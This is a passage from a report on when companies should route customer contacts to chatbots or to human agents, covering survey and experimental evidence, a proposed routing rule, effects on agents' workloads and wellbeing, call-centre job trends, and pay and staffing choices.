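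These results don't fully support the claim. Fewer than half of CGS's respondents preferred a person for harder requests, and both surveys deal with complexity, not distress. Many chatbots at the time only matched keywords or offered a menu, so someone who refused to discuss a billing dispute with one probably judged its abilities fairly, but that judgement may no longer hold.

Testing the claim today requires distinguishing between what clients say they prefer, what they choose, how satisfied they are and whether anyone solves their problem. A passenger might say he prefers to talk to a person but use the chatbot because the phone queue is 40 minutes long. He might then rate the chatbot highly because it was polite, and find out a week later that his refund never arrived.

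### What clients say they prefer

Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory firm, ran the largest recent survey, questioning 3,566 customers, including business customers, in February and March 2026. Half said that service was easier when companies used generative AI, but 87% said the option of reaching a human agent was essential. People can hold both views, because they may want to be able to reach a person without wanting to start with one. When Gartner asked people who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a human.

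Companies that sell customer service software have published more dramatic figures. In *Australians shun AI customer service for human help*, Lagonsin (2026) reports a survey by the communications software company Twilio, which found that 83% of Australians try to get past AI agents to a person. They spend an average of 101 seconds doing so, while an AI interaction saves 63 seconds. Trying to reach a person can still make sense, because someone whose problem the AI can't solve saves no time by staying with it. The 101 seconds may also reflect how hard some companies make it to reach a person.

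*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI service agents. Only 13.6% trusted AI with complex requests, but about 85% said they were likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa has an interest in the second figure, and it is easy to approve of a hypothetical system that works. Still, the two answers suggest that much of the objection is to chatbots that fail. The most common complaint was that bots don't understand the customer, ahead of long waits.

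Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) argues that even a capable machine's answer "often feels hollow" in complex cases. Bain is a consultancy and this is more an argument than a finding, but it is plausible, especially when the answer is no. A client who is refused by a person can explain why his case is different. McGill's *Customer service chatbots are everywhere, but people prefer human agents* (2025) says a human agent might make an exception for a shopper who misses a 30-day return deadline by a day or two. That shopper may want a person because only a person can make the exception.

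An employer could give a chatbot the same discretion. If it did, some of this preference might disappear.

### What clients choose

In the same survey, Gartner (2026) found that 49% of customers would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had provided one, while 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent contact. Gartner attributes the gap to past bad experiences. But Gartner asked what people would have done if a chatbot had been available, so some of the 49% presumably dealt with companies that didn't have one. The gap therefore doesn't show how many people saw a chatbot and avoided it.

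Gibson (2026) reports in *Customers prefer third-party GenAI to chatbots* that the use of companies' own chatbots has not changed significantly since 2022, although the technology has improved greatly. Over the past year, the use of outside tools such as ChatGPT for service problems nearly doubled. Customers are now about three times as likely to use an outside tool as a company's chatbot, according to Gartner (2026).

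Clients aren't avoiding AI in general, since people still turn to ChatGPT first even though it normally can't see an airline's baggage records or issue a refund. Perhaps they trust it more than the airline's chatbot because the airline doesn't run it, or like it because they don't have to get past it to reach an agent. Either way, an employer whose chatbot gets little use shouldn't assume that its clients want a person for everything.

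### Whether the problem gets solved

Companies often judge a chatbot by the share of conversations that end without a transfer to staff, which counts customers who gave up as successes. Suppose 100 passengers use an airline's chatbot and 80 are not transferred to an agent. If 25 of those 80 phone within a week about the same problem, the chatbot solved at most 55 cases, and fewer if some passengers abandoned their claims. Counting repeat contacts gives a much better estimate, and most companies already have the records.

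Satisfaction scores don't show whether a client's problem was solved, because clients usually give them before they know whether the promised refund will come. An airline could improve its ratings with a warmer chatbot without losing fewer bags. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), which varied a model's emotional sensitivity in a simulated IT support chat, raises the related concern that people may put too much trust in a system that sounds humanlike and caring.

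Evidence on how well human agents and chatbots communicate is also of limited use here. McGill's *Despite rapid rise of AI chatbots in customer service* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 500,000 service interactions in which human agents followed and mirrored customers' language better than chatbots did. But an agent can follow a customer's language without fixing the problem, and current models follow language better than most chatbots in use before August 2025.

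A chatbot's mistake can leave clients uneasy even after a person takes over. In *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 236 and 364 participants, in which a scripted shopping chatbot gave false product information. When a human agent stepped in, participants' frustration eased, but their discomfort at having relied on a wrong source did not ease significantly. The participants were imagining themselves as shoppers and had no money at stake, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the finding is a reason to send contacts the chatbot is likely to get wrong straight to a person rather than rely on a later transfer.

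In Gartner's survey, only 27% of customers were willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If a chatbot fails one client in five, and people act as they say they will, about 15% of its users will refuse to use it again after one contact. A company that has its chatbot handle too many kinds of request at the start could therefore drive away clients whose simple questions the chatbot would have answered well.

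### How people respond to kind words from AI

Clients dislike chatbots, yet people rate AI's supportive messages highly when they don't know where the messages came from. Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, showed 193 people replies to Reddit posts about work, parenting and relationships. On average, replies from GPT-4 and two smaller models seemed more empathetic than human ones. However, a single research assistant wrote all the human replies, so the result may partly reflect that person's writing. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) had similar results with replies about verbal harassment, where people felt more heard after reading GPT-4o's replies than after reading those of human experts or non-experts.

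Telling people that a reply came from AI takes away some of this advantage. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation they were in, then gave them a reply from a human or an AI and labelled it, sometimes falsely, as coming from one or the other. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard if they thought the reply came from AI. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by humans and AI.

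*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study by Rubin and colleagues (2025) that isolated the effect of the label. Everyone received AI-written replies, randomly labelled as written by a human or by AI. People found the replies labelled as human more empathetic, but rated them lower the more they suspected that the supposed human author had used AI to edit them. This is a problem for tools that draft sympathetic replies for agents. If clients begin to assume that every kind message is AI-written, agents who write their own may get less credit for it too.

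Replies labeled as AI-written can still seem more compassionate than human ones. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, outside observers rated AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which was which. However, they were judging messages meant for somebody else.

Wenger and colleagues tested something closer to real service by letting people choose between human and AI replies. In each round, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died, and picked a reply from one of two piles, truthfully labelled "human" and "AI". The table shows how often people chose a human and how much higher they rated AI's replies for empathy and similar qualities on a seven-point scale.

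| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | Research assistants | 57% | 0.9 |
| 196 students | Research assistants | 58% | 0.8 |
| 195 students | Crisis responders and others selected for quality | 62% | 0.2 |

People preferred humans but liked AI's replies more when they chose them. The preference was mild, since they chose a human 57% of the time, or in about 11 rounds out of 20, and some participants may have alternated out of curiosity. AI's replies also had only a very small lead over those of good human writers, though the situations differed too. An airline with experienced agents has less to gain from AI's kind words than one whose agents are exhausted or new.

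The averages don't show how much people differed. In the first group, 61% chose a human in most rounds and 25% chose AI in most rounds. A company will annoy some upset clients whether it sends them all to a person or all to a chatbot. The simplest solution is to ask clients which they prefer.

None of these experiments involved a client with a problem for the company to fix. Someone whose father has died may be grateful for a kind message from his bank, but he also needs the bank to unfreeze the account. The bank can't tell from an empathy rating which of its staff or systems will do that properly.

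### Angry clients

Many companies give their chatbots a name, a friendly face and phrases such as "I completely understand." *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) reviews research suggesting that angry people may judge a company more harshly if its chatbot is humanlike. One likely reason is that they expect human flexibility from the chatbot and don't get it. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* cites a 2023 study in which emotional sensitivity backfired when customers knew it came from AI, because they thought it was inauthentic.

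Employers still have some reason to use humanlike chatbots. Monteith and colleagues cite evidence that clients lose less trust in them after a misunderstanding and are less likely to switch to a human agent after a failure. A manager might count fewer transfers as a success, but clients whose problems the chatbot can't solve wait longer for help.

A chatbot that deals with angry clients should probably keep its replies plain. It can apologise once, give the delivery date or say that it doesn't have one, and offer to transfer the client to a person. That may be enough for an angry client with a simple question, and if the chatbot answers it well, a human agent doesn't have to take the client's insults.

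The case for a person is stronger when the client is angry because the company has already let him down. A client who has already had two apologies needs someone who can find out what went wrong and fix it. Zhang and Narayandas's field experiment on AI suggestions for agents offers some evidence for using a person in these cases. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, reports that the AI in their experiment did poorly when agents had to recover from an earlier service failure.

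Human agents were still handling those chats, so the finding doesn't directly compare people with a chatbot alone. But if AI suggestions make agents less effective in such cases, it would be optimistic to expect a chatbot to do better on its own. Employers who use drafting tools could switch them off when a client returns with the same problem.

### Embarrassing requests

Embarrassment can make clients prefer a language model to human staff. A man who wants to ask a pharmacy about an itch, or tell his electricity supplier that he can't pay, may not want a stranger to hear it. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people who seek emotional support from language models value them partly because they don't feel judged. The researchers call this "consequence-free support". A client with an embarrassing problem could easily want the same from a company.

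Research on whether clients open up more to software or to people is mixed. Monteith and colleagues cite evidence that some people disclose more to a computer than to a human during health screening. But they also cite research in which people who needed empathy, as in counselling, put less effort into opening up to a chatbot, even if they were embarrassed. Humanlike chatbots that ask sensitive questions can get less honest answers, presumably because people try to impress them. Vivek Astvansh, the McGill researcher who analysed the 500,000 interactions, says that shoppers who want sensitive information seek out human agents.

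Part of the disagreement may come from the word "sensitive", which can describe matters involving money or shame. Most people would probably want someone accountable to look into an unexplained credit card charge. When a client is ashamed of a problem, such as an itch, a chatbot is most suitable if he wants information or a standard form, and less suitable if he wants to be understood.

For requests about sensitive subjects such as debt, an employer could offer a chatbot without a name or face alongside a human agent. The employer should tell clients before the chat starts who can read it and whether the company stores it, because a chat may feel free of consequences even when the company keeps a full record.

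### When clients don't know they are talking to AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports the most striking result in favour of AI, from two randomised field experiments with a loan-collection company. Borrowers could not choose whether they dealt with human staff or an AI agent, and the agent did not identify itself as AI. The AI displayed the emotions specified in the company's instructions more accurately than staff did.

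Whether this helped depended on the instructions. When they called for a positive tone with borrowers who were slightly late and a negative one with those who repeatedly missed payments, the AI collected 49 to 94% more than staff. Its advantage was larger when the suitable emotion was negative. When the instructions didn't suit the borrower, the AI did worse than staff because it followed them anyway.

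Human collectors apparently followed instructions less closely than the AI, which protected the company when the instructions were bad. A collector told to sound stern may speak more gently after hearing that a borrower has just lost her job. The AI's obedience made it profitable, but it would also make the AI more dangerous if a company gave it effective but cruel instructions.

The results measure what the company gained. They don't show that borrowers preferred the AI or benefited from dealing with it, and a borrower who pays sooner under pressure may then be late with the rent. A company that tells borrowers they are dealing with an AI also can't expect the same results. People value kind words less when they know that AI wrote them, and a stern voice may also have less effect if the borrower knows that nobody is disappointed in him. These experiments can't show how large the effect of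 disclosure would be.

The researchers recommend using AI to reduce burnout among staff, which is a reasonable goal in debt collection. Sounding displeased all day with people in trouble is emotional labour, just as sounding delighted is. One could also argue that the borrower loses nothing, because a human collector who puts on a stern voice is faking too.

That argument leaves out what the borrower believes. He thinks a person is listening, so he may explain his circumstances hoping for sympathy, or pay because he feels ashamed in front of someone. The company profits from a belief it knows is false, held by people who are often short of money and frightened. An employer that wants to spare its collectors this work should tell borrowers they are dealing with an AI and accept lower returns if necessary. It should also let borrowers in difficulty reach someone who can change the terms of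 the loan.

### Legal rights to a human agent

The law increasingly limits this kind of concealment, at least in Europe. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious. This requirement does not entitle clients to be transferred to a person.

Clients also have a legal right to deal with a person in some cases. EU data protection law generally lets people ask for a human to review a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, such as the refusal of a loan. This right doesn't cover ordinary conversations, so it wouldn't help a passenger who wants to discuss a missing bag. An EU directive that member states had to apply from June 2026 also lets consumers ask for a person when a company sells them financial services remotely and uses online tools such as chatbots to explain the contract.

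Spain went further in December 2025, passing a customer service law that stops large companies and suppliers of basic services from relying on automated answers alone. They have a year to adapt. In 2025, US senators proposed a federal right to be transferred to a human agent. Employers need to check the rules for each country and industry, particularly if they serve clients abroad.

### A rule for routing contacts

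No trial appears to have tested a complete rule for dividing contacts between chatbots and staff, but the evidence supports a few priorities. An employer could apply them in this order.

1. Client choice. If the client asks for a person, transfer him, along with everything he has already typed. He shouldn't have to argue or ask twice.

2. Stakes. If a mistake could cause serious harm, start with a person. This includes injury, danger, fraud, threats and the loss of medicine or electricity.

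3. Earlier failures. If the client is back about the same problem, or the company has already given him wrong information, start with an agent who has the authority to fix it.

4. Complexity. If the answer depends on judgement or an exception to a rule, send it to staff. If it only takes many steps, a good chatbot may manage it.

5. Emotion. If the client is upset or embarrassed but none of the above applies, offer the choice of a person or a chatbot at once.

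6. Everything else. Let the chatbot try, but only with kinds of request it has reliably solved before, and transfer the client after one failed attempt.

Emotion comes late in the list partly because software is bad at detecting it, as agents at the Chinese power company found. Repeat contacts and words such as "fraud" or "oxygen" are easier to check, and a client who wants a person can say so. Strong feeling is also a poor guide to what somebody needs, since a furious passenger may only want a delivery date and a polite one may be describing a theft from his account.

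How reliable a chatbot has to be depends on how much harm its failures do. As a rough illustration using Twilio's figures, if a chatbot saves a client 63 seconds when it works and wastes 101 when it doesn't, he breaks even on time when it solves about 62% of requests. At 90%, he saves an average of 47 seconds. But for someone with a serious problem, lost time is the least of the harms, and a failed chat may make him angrier with the agent who takes over. For most requests, a minimum nearer 90% is more sensible than 62%.

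The table applies the rule to four contacts.

| Contact | What decides it | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger asks how many bags he can take | Simple question, little at stake | Chatbot |
| A passenger who waited an hour on hold and has sent his claim number asks, "When the hell can I expect my baggage?" | The company has already failed him | An agent who can trace the bag |
| A woman cancels a flight for her husband, who has just died | Simple task, strong emotion | Immediate choice of an agent or a short form |
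| A man tells his electricity supplier that he can't pay this month | Embarrassment, and possibly high stakes | Choice of chatbot or agent; an agent if he may lose his supply or depends on medical equipment |

The delayed bag is the hardest transfer to justify to an employer worried about its staff, because it deliberately sends an angry man to an agent. If the tracking system has a firm delivery time, the chatbot could give it to him while he waits, and he might leave satisfied. If it doesn't, the chatbot can only apologise again, and he will probably reach an agent later, even angrier. The agent should have the tracking information and the power to offer compensation before she takes the chat. Otherwise the transfer exposes her to his anger and does little to help either of them.

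Many bereaved people would want to speak to a person, but the widow may be making her tenth such call of the day and dread explaining the death again. A company could be wrong to assume that only a person will do. A form that asks for the booking number and promises a full refund could be kinder than a conversation. She should be able to choose between the form and a person without first telling a chatbot how she feels.

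The man who can't pay might choose the chatbot out of shame and accept a standard payment plan that he can't afford. The chatbot should ask whether anyone at home relies on powered medical equipment and whether he could still pay for food and heating under the plan. If his answers are worrying, it should tell him that it will bring in a human agent who can change the terms, and then do so.

This depends on someone being there to answer. A client who asks for a person at 2 a.m. and has to queue for 40 minutes doesn't have much of a choice. A company that can't staff the night shift can offer to call clients back at a time they pick, but it still needs someone on duty for contacts involving fraud or danger. An employer that has already cut staff because it expected the chatbot to handle most contacts may be unable to follow the rule at all.

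## Planning the jobs that remain once chatbots take routine contacts

A rule for routing contacts also determines what agents do all day. If a chatbot answers questions about baggage allowances and agents deal with people whose bags are lost, clients may get good service while the agents' work becomes harder to bear.

Companies usually promise the opposite, that the chatbot will take the dull contacts and leave staff with more interesting ones. Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* cites McKinsey figures in which roughly half of customer service agents leave after a year, with stress and monotony among the reasons. A chatbot could relieve the monotony but add to the stress, because calm contacts may be dull but also give agents a break from angry customers.

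### How the mix of contacts changes

Suppose 100 people contact an airline, and 20 of these contacts are upsetting for the agents who answer. If a chatbot takes 60 of the calm ones, the agents handle the remaining 40, including all 20 upsetting ones. The upsetting share of their contacts rises from 20% to 50%, even though customers are no ruder than before.

How bad this is for an agent depends on how many colleagues she still has. Suppose she used to handle 40 contacts a day, and a calm one takes 6 minutes and an upsetting one 12. The table shows her day at different staffing levels.

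| Staffing | Contacts a day | Upsetting contacts | Time with clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 40 | 8 | 4.8 hours |
| Chatbot, all staff stay | 16 | 8 | 2.4 hours |
| Chatbot, 50% fewer staff | 32 | 16 | 4.8 hours |
| Chatbot, 60% fewer staff | 40 | 20 | 6 hours |

If the airline keeps everyone, she has the same eight upsetting conversations and much more time to recover from them. If it cuts staff by 60% to match the fall in contacts, she has 20 such conversations. She also spends over an hour longer with clients, because the contacts that remain are the long ones.

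If the chatbot takes only calm contacts, any cut in staff hours gives the remaining staff more upsetting contacts per hour. Cutting hours by a quarter raises that rate by a third. The rate is a better figure for an employer to track than the share of contacts that are upsetting, which is 50% in all three rows with a chatbot, from the quietest day to the worst.

Real chatbots sort clients less neatly. A chatbot spares an agent an unpleasant conversation when it gives an angry passenger his delivery date, but it can also make a calm passenger angry if it fails. If 10 of the 60 people who use the chatbot come back annoyed, agents get 50 contacts, 30 of them upsetting.

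### What happened at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, published in May 2026, reports an experiment on this kind of work with 647 customer service workers at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. The experiment covered 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, all the workers handled their chats themselves. For the next 17 days, 302 of them, whom Alibaba had chosen at random, also supervised an AI system that talked to clients and carried out service tasks on its own. The other 345 continued as before.

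The AI took only standard requests, which made up about 6% of all chats. A worker was responsible for each of these and took over 65% of them, either because an algorithm flagged a problem or because she decided to step in. The AI therefore finished only about 2% of a worker's chats without help, far too few to make the rest of her day noticeably harder. A current model would probably finish many more, leaving workers with fewer failed chats to rescue but also fewer easy ones.

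Clients' ratings of the standard chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale when the AI was involved, although clients came back with the same problem about as often as before. To find out where the problems arose, the researchers compared each of the AI's 11,069 chats with a similar one that a worker without AI had handled from start to finish. The table shows the differences. The researchers read logarithmic differences in length as percentages, which exaggerates the falls and understates the rises, so the percentages here are corrected.

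| What happened | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Rating | Clients who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | −0.86 | No clear change |
| The algorithm flagged a request the AI couldn't handle | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The algorithm flagged an upset client | 9% | 50% longer | −0.93 | 6 percentage points more |
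| The worker stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | −0.52 | 3 points fewer (p < 0.1) |

Workers could successfully take over a chat when the AI had only reached the limit of its abilities. These chats took longer, but clients were as satisfied as if a person had helped them throughout. Outcomes were worse on every measure when the client was already upset.

Part of that gap is probably due to how the chats were compared. The researchers matched them on 12 characteristics of the client, the worker and the conversation, but they picked the AI's chats, unlike the others, because the client had become upset. Angry clients give low ratings whoever helps them. Only 17% of chats in the experiment had a rating.

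### Why upset clients got less effort

After taking over from the AI, workers sent upset clients an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 when the problem was technical. A language model scored the transcripts and found that workers also asked upset clients for less information, offered fewer solutions and took less initiative, but showed almost the same empathy. They seem to have kept sounding kind while doing less to fix the problem. This could be surface acting, though transcripts can't show what the workers felt.

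The researchers think workers gave up because the chats seemed beyond saving. That is plausible, but the drop in effort was modest, about one message per chat, and there may have been less left to try. Pay could also have played a part. The workers were freelancers whom Alibaba paid per chat, with a quality bonus that multiplied their pay for most chats but seems not to have applied to the standard ones. A worker therefore earned little extra by persisting with an angry client. But this was also true of chats about technical problems, so pay alone can't explain why workers put less effort into helping upset clients.

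Timing is another possible explanation. Judging by the published averages, the AI had exchanged roughly seven rounds of messages with an upset client before a worker took over, compared with about three when the problem was technical and fewer than four when the worker stepped in on her own initiative. By then, an upset client has explained himself several times and may not want to do it again for someone new.

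Chats went better when workers stepped in early, but workers chose when to step in and may have picked the chats that looked easiest to rescue. The evidence supports trying earlier handovers but doesn't prove that they work.

The experiment also found a benefit in the other 94% of chats, in which the AI took no part. Workers typically had about three chats open at once. Workers who had the AI switched away from the chats it wasn't used in slightly less often, and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one, from an average of 213 seconds. Clients rated these chats 0.09 points higher. The changes are small but fit the optimistic prediction that handing over easy work leaves people more attention for the rest.

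The researchers had logs, transcripts and clients' ratings but did not ask the workers how they felt, so the lower effort with upset clients could reflect exhaustion or a sensible judgement that the chat could not be saved. Their warning that a team that only rescued failed AI chats might burn out is a prediction rather than a finding.

### Better for skilled agents, worse for others

Luo, Jia and colleagues did examine this question in an earlier experiment in sales, described in *From Mundane to Creative*. Agents at a telemarketing company phoned people to sell them credit cards, and spent most of their day trying to get through or dealing with people who hung up. The company then had a chatbot make the first contact and pass on only those who showed some interest. After that, nearly all of an agent's calls were real conversations.

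*When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Fox School of Business, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,144 potential customers to 40 agents working with or without a chatbot. Agents with the chatbot answered 2.33 times as many questions that its training hadn't covered as agents without it, and nearly twice the share of their customers took a card.

The researchers then interviewed 28 agents. The most skilled found the work harder but enjoyed it more, with better moods and higher morale, and they wanted the chatbot to take on more. Their job satisfaction also rose, according to a second summary from Fox School of Business (2025). Less skilled agents felt nervous, demoralised and rejected, because they now spent the whole day with serious customers they struggled to persuade. Many wanted the chatbot to do no more than it already did. Luo and colleagues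 report that all groups performed better on their sales calls with AI, so a manager who looked only at results could have missed how some agents felt.

The interviews covered a small number of people and did not measure burnout, and the chatbot followed a script. The change was also probably easier to bear than it would be in customer service, because the chatbot took over the unpleasant hang-ups and left agents with people who were at least willing to talk. An airline's chatbot handles the pleasant contacts and leaves agents with the complaints. If less skilled agents struggled at the telemarketing company, they could easily struggle more at the airline.

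By contrast, tools that help agents find answers tend to benefit beginners. In *Generative AI at Work*, suggested replies helped newer agents most, and Zhang and Narayandas found that newer and weaker chat agents felt better with AI. Suggestions give beginners some of an expert's knowledge, whereas a chatbot that answers first takes away the easy contacts they would have learned from. An employer that introduces such a chatbot therefore has more reason to give its agents a tool that suggests answers.

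Interviews with service staff don't establish how they feel about handling a harder mix of contacts. The power company workers Qin and colleagues interviewed described an assistant that worked alongside them, rather than a chatbot that took the easy calls.

### AI and the average worker

Workplace Insight's *Workplace AI doesn’t appear to be having a negative effect on wellbeing* describes a larger study by Osea Giuntella, Luca Stella and Johannes King, who used two decades of data from a panel that interviews the same Germans repeatedly. People in occupations more exposed to AI did no worse on life satisfaction, job satisfaction or mental health. Their physical health was slightly better and they worked slightly fewer hours.

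When the researchers used people's own reports of how much AI they encountered, they found small negative effects on job and life satisfaction. Perhaps some people feel worse because they believe AI threatens their jobs. The first measure may also have been too crude. HCAMag's *AI's impact on employee wellbeing, according to science* notes that it treats everyone in an occupation as equally exposed, so an agent whose chatbot takes the boring calls would get the same score as one whose employer has cut half her team.

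In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) avoided this problem by asking 5,742 Finnish employees about their own use of AI. Heavier use had no systematic link with job satisfaction. People who used AI were more engaged in their work, though they could still have been exhausted. The survey dates from 2023, when only 9% of respondents used AI themselves, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on satisfaction.

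*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* found a weak link between AI and lower wellbeing among over 8,000 employees in the EU. Its measure of AI included software that tracks workers or assigns their tasks, so the link may have little to do with chatbots.

These results are a good reason to reject the claim that AI makes workers in general miserable. They are much less informative about call centres, because client-facing staff whose routine contacts are now handled by a chatbot make up a small part of any national sample. The average could easily hide harm to them, particularly if office workers elsewhere benefit. The German study also left out young workers, who are the most likely to be new to a job.

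### How many jobs are left

Call-centre employment has shrunk modestly so far. The number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

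That comparison makes a general slowdown in office hiring an unlikely explanation for the result in the middle-income countries. Other explanations are still possible, such as companies having hired too many people during the pandemic or clients having switched from phone calls to apps.

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures cited by Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Some of this work may have moved abroad. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-centre employment is still growing quickly.

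The Philippines is the best-known exception to the decline. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan cites industry figures showing that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growing 3.7% to 1.68 million. These figures don't strictly contradict Revelio Labs, because they include back-office work and because one country can grow while the world total falls.

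Punongbayan cautions that hiring might have grown faster without AI, and that companies can cut some jobs while adding others. The industry has lowered its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, but he thinks the first target was too ambitious. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad could also slow hiring.

Beginners seem to be more at risk than experienced staff. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which American companies that adopted AI hired 13% fewer workers aged 22 to 25. In Denmark, effects on employment were below 1%. Neither figure is specific to call centres, where a company can reduce its workforce quickly just by not replacing people who leave. Contact Center Pipeline estimates that 30 to 45% of American contact-centre staff leave each year.

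Revelio Labs found that half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs in middle-income countries went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, software or similar fields, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher. Employers that present a chatbot as relief from emotional strain should also consider the income agents lose if it replaces them.

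### Companies that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a company that regretted replacing its staff. According to IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy*, Klarna's chief executive said in early 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The company stopped hiring, and its overall headcount fell by about 22%, mostly because people left. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him admitting that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting freelance agents.

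Klarna kept using AI, though. A spokesperson told Fortune at the time that the company was "very much still AI-first" and would continue to leave most vacancies unfilled. By November 2025, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025), the chief executive was saying that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. A year later, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced another assistant, which shops on customers' behalf. Klarna's experience is better evidence for keeping people available than for doing without a chatbot.

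The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more completely. In 2025 it introduced a voice bot, which it said would free staff for more complex problems, and cut 45 customer service jobs. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that the number of calls rose instead, and that the bank withdrew the cuts within weeks. The case is small, but it shows how a failed forecast affects the remaining staff, who get more calls just as they lose colleagues.

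It is hard to say how common such reversals are. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that complaints had led online shops and financial technology companies to quietly rehire some of the staff they had replaced, including customer service workers. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027, half of the companies that blamed AI for cutting staff will hire people to do similar work under different job titles. But Gartner also thinks that most recent cuts had more to do with the economy than with AI. A company that used AI as a convenient explanation may hire again when business improves, whether or not its chatbot works.

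Rehiring doesn't necessarily restore the old jobs. A company may bring people back as freelancers, as Klarna did, and give them only the contacts the chatbot couldn't resolve.

### Deciding on staffing and recovery time

The safest course is to introduce the chatbot first and decide on staffing later. For several months, an employer can keep staff hours constant while it counts transfers, repeat contacts and upsetting contacts per hour. If the chatbot works well, the employer can reduce hours as people leave. At American rates of turnover, a centre could shrink by a third in about a year without dismissing anyone. Harder work may make people quit faster than planned, so the employer needs to be ready to start hiring again.

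Some of the time saved should go to the agents who stay. In the airline example, 100 contacts took agents 720 minutes before the chatbot and 360 after it. Giving agents five minutes off after each upsetting contact would use 100 of the 360 minutes saved, and the airline could still cut hours by 36%. An agent would then have 12 or 13 upsetting contacts a day instead of 8, each followed by a break. To keep the number at 8, the airline could not cut hours at all. Experiments suggest short breaks reduce fatigue, but nobody knows whether they would make up for the extra upsetting contacts.

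Another option is to leave some of the calm contacts with staff. If the chatbot took 40 of them instead of 60, a third of the contacts left for staff would be upsetting, rather than half. This would take 120 minutes of staff time, slightly more than the breaks, and agents wouldn't be resting while they answered questions about baggage. For experienced agents, the breaks are probably a better use of the time.

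Beginners are different because they need the practice. They could start mostly on calm contacts, with a tool that suggests answers, and move on to harder ones with an experienced colleague listening. Punongbayan recommends paid apprenticeships because an industry that automates its simple work may run short of people who can do the difficult work. The less skilled telemarketing agents asked for more training and the chance to learn from what their skilled colleagues said on calls.

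An employer also has to decide who takes over when the chatbot fails. The Alibaba researchers suggest that a specialised team might spot trouble sooner, but its members would deal with frustrated clients all day and gradually forget how to do the rest of the job. Rotation seems a better compromise. An agent might spend two hours of her shift taking over failed chats and the rest on ordinary contacts, so she could concentrate on the AI's chats while she is responsible for them.

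### Pay and handovers

Pay rules that were fair before the chatbot can become unfair when the average contact takes longer. In the airline example, it rose from 7.2 minutes to 9. An agent paid per contact would earn 20% less for the same hours, and one with a target of 40 contacts a day would need an extra 72 minutes to meet it. The employer should either raise the rate and lower the target or pay by the hour. If the easy part of the job has gone, there is also a good case for higher pay, since the work now takes more skill.

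Bonuses based on clients' ratings cause a similar problem. At Alibaba, clients who were already upset when a worker took over from the chatbot gave ratings almost a point lower. A worker whose bonus depended on those ratings would lose money because the chatbot had failed. Leaving these chats out of the bonus protects her but gives her no reward for persisting. It would be fairer to compare her with colleagues who took over similar chats, and to look at how often the client had to come back about the same problem.

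Transferring a client after one failed attempt, as the routing rule requires, also gives the agent a calmer client. By the time software detects a client's anger, the client has usually been through several useless exchanges. Agents should also be able to step in whenever they like, although an agent with three other chats open won't often be watching.

Early handovers send agents some clients whom the chatbot would have satisfied on its second try. An employer with enough contacts can measure the trade-off by having the chatbot hand over after one failed attempt in a random half of its chats and after two in the other half. The employer should compare the two halves on repeat contacts, the number of chats that reach agents, and how draining agents find those chats, because more clients who are calmer could be easier or harder on agents than a few furious ones.

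## Protecting workers who confide in a chatbot

A customer service agent who spends her shift on complaints a chatbot couldn't resolve has more to talk about, but fewer colleagues to confide in. She may already be confiding in ChatGPT on her own phone, whether or not her employer has bought a support tool. This may help her, but the chatbot could also replace someone who would have helped her more, deepen a grievance, miss a crisis, or leave a record that other people can read.

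### How many workers already do this

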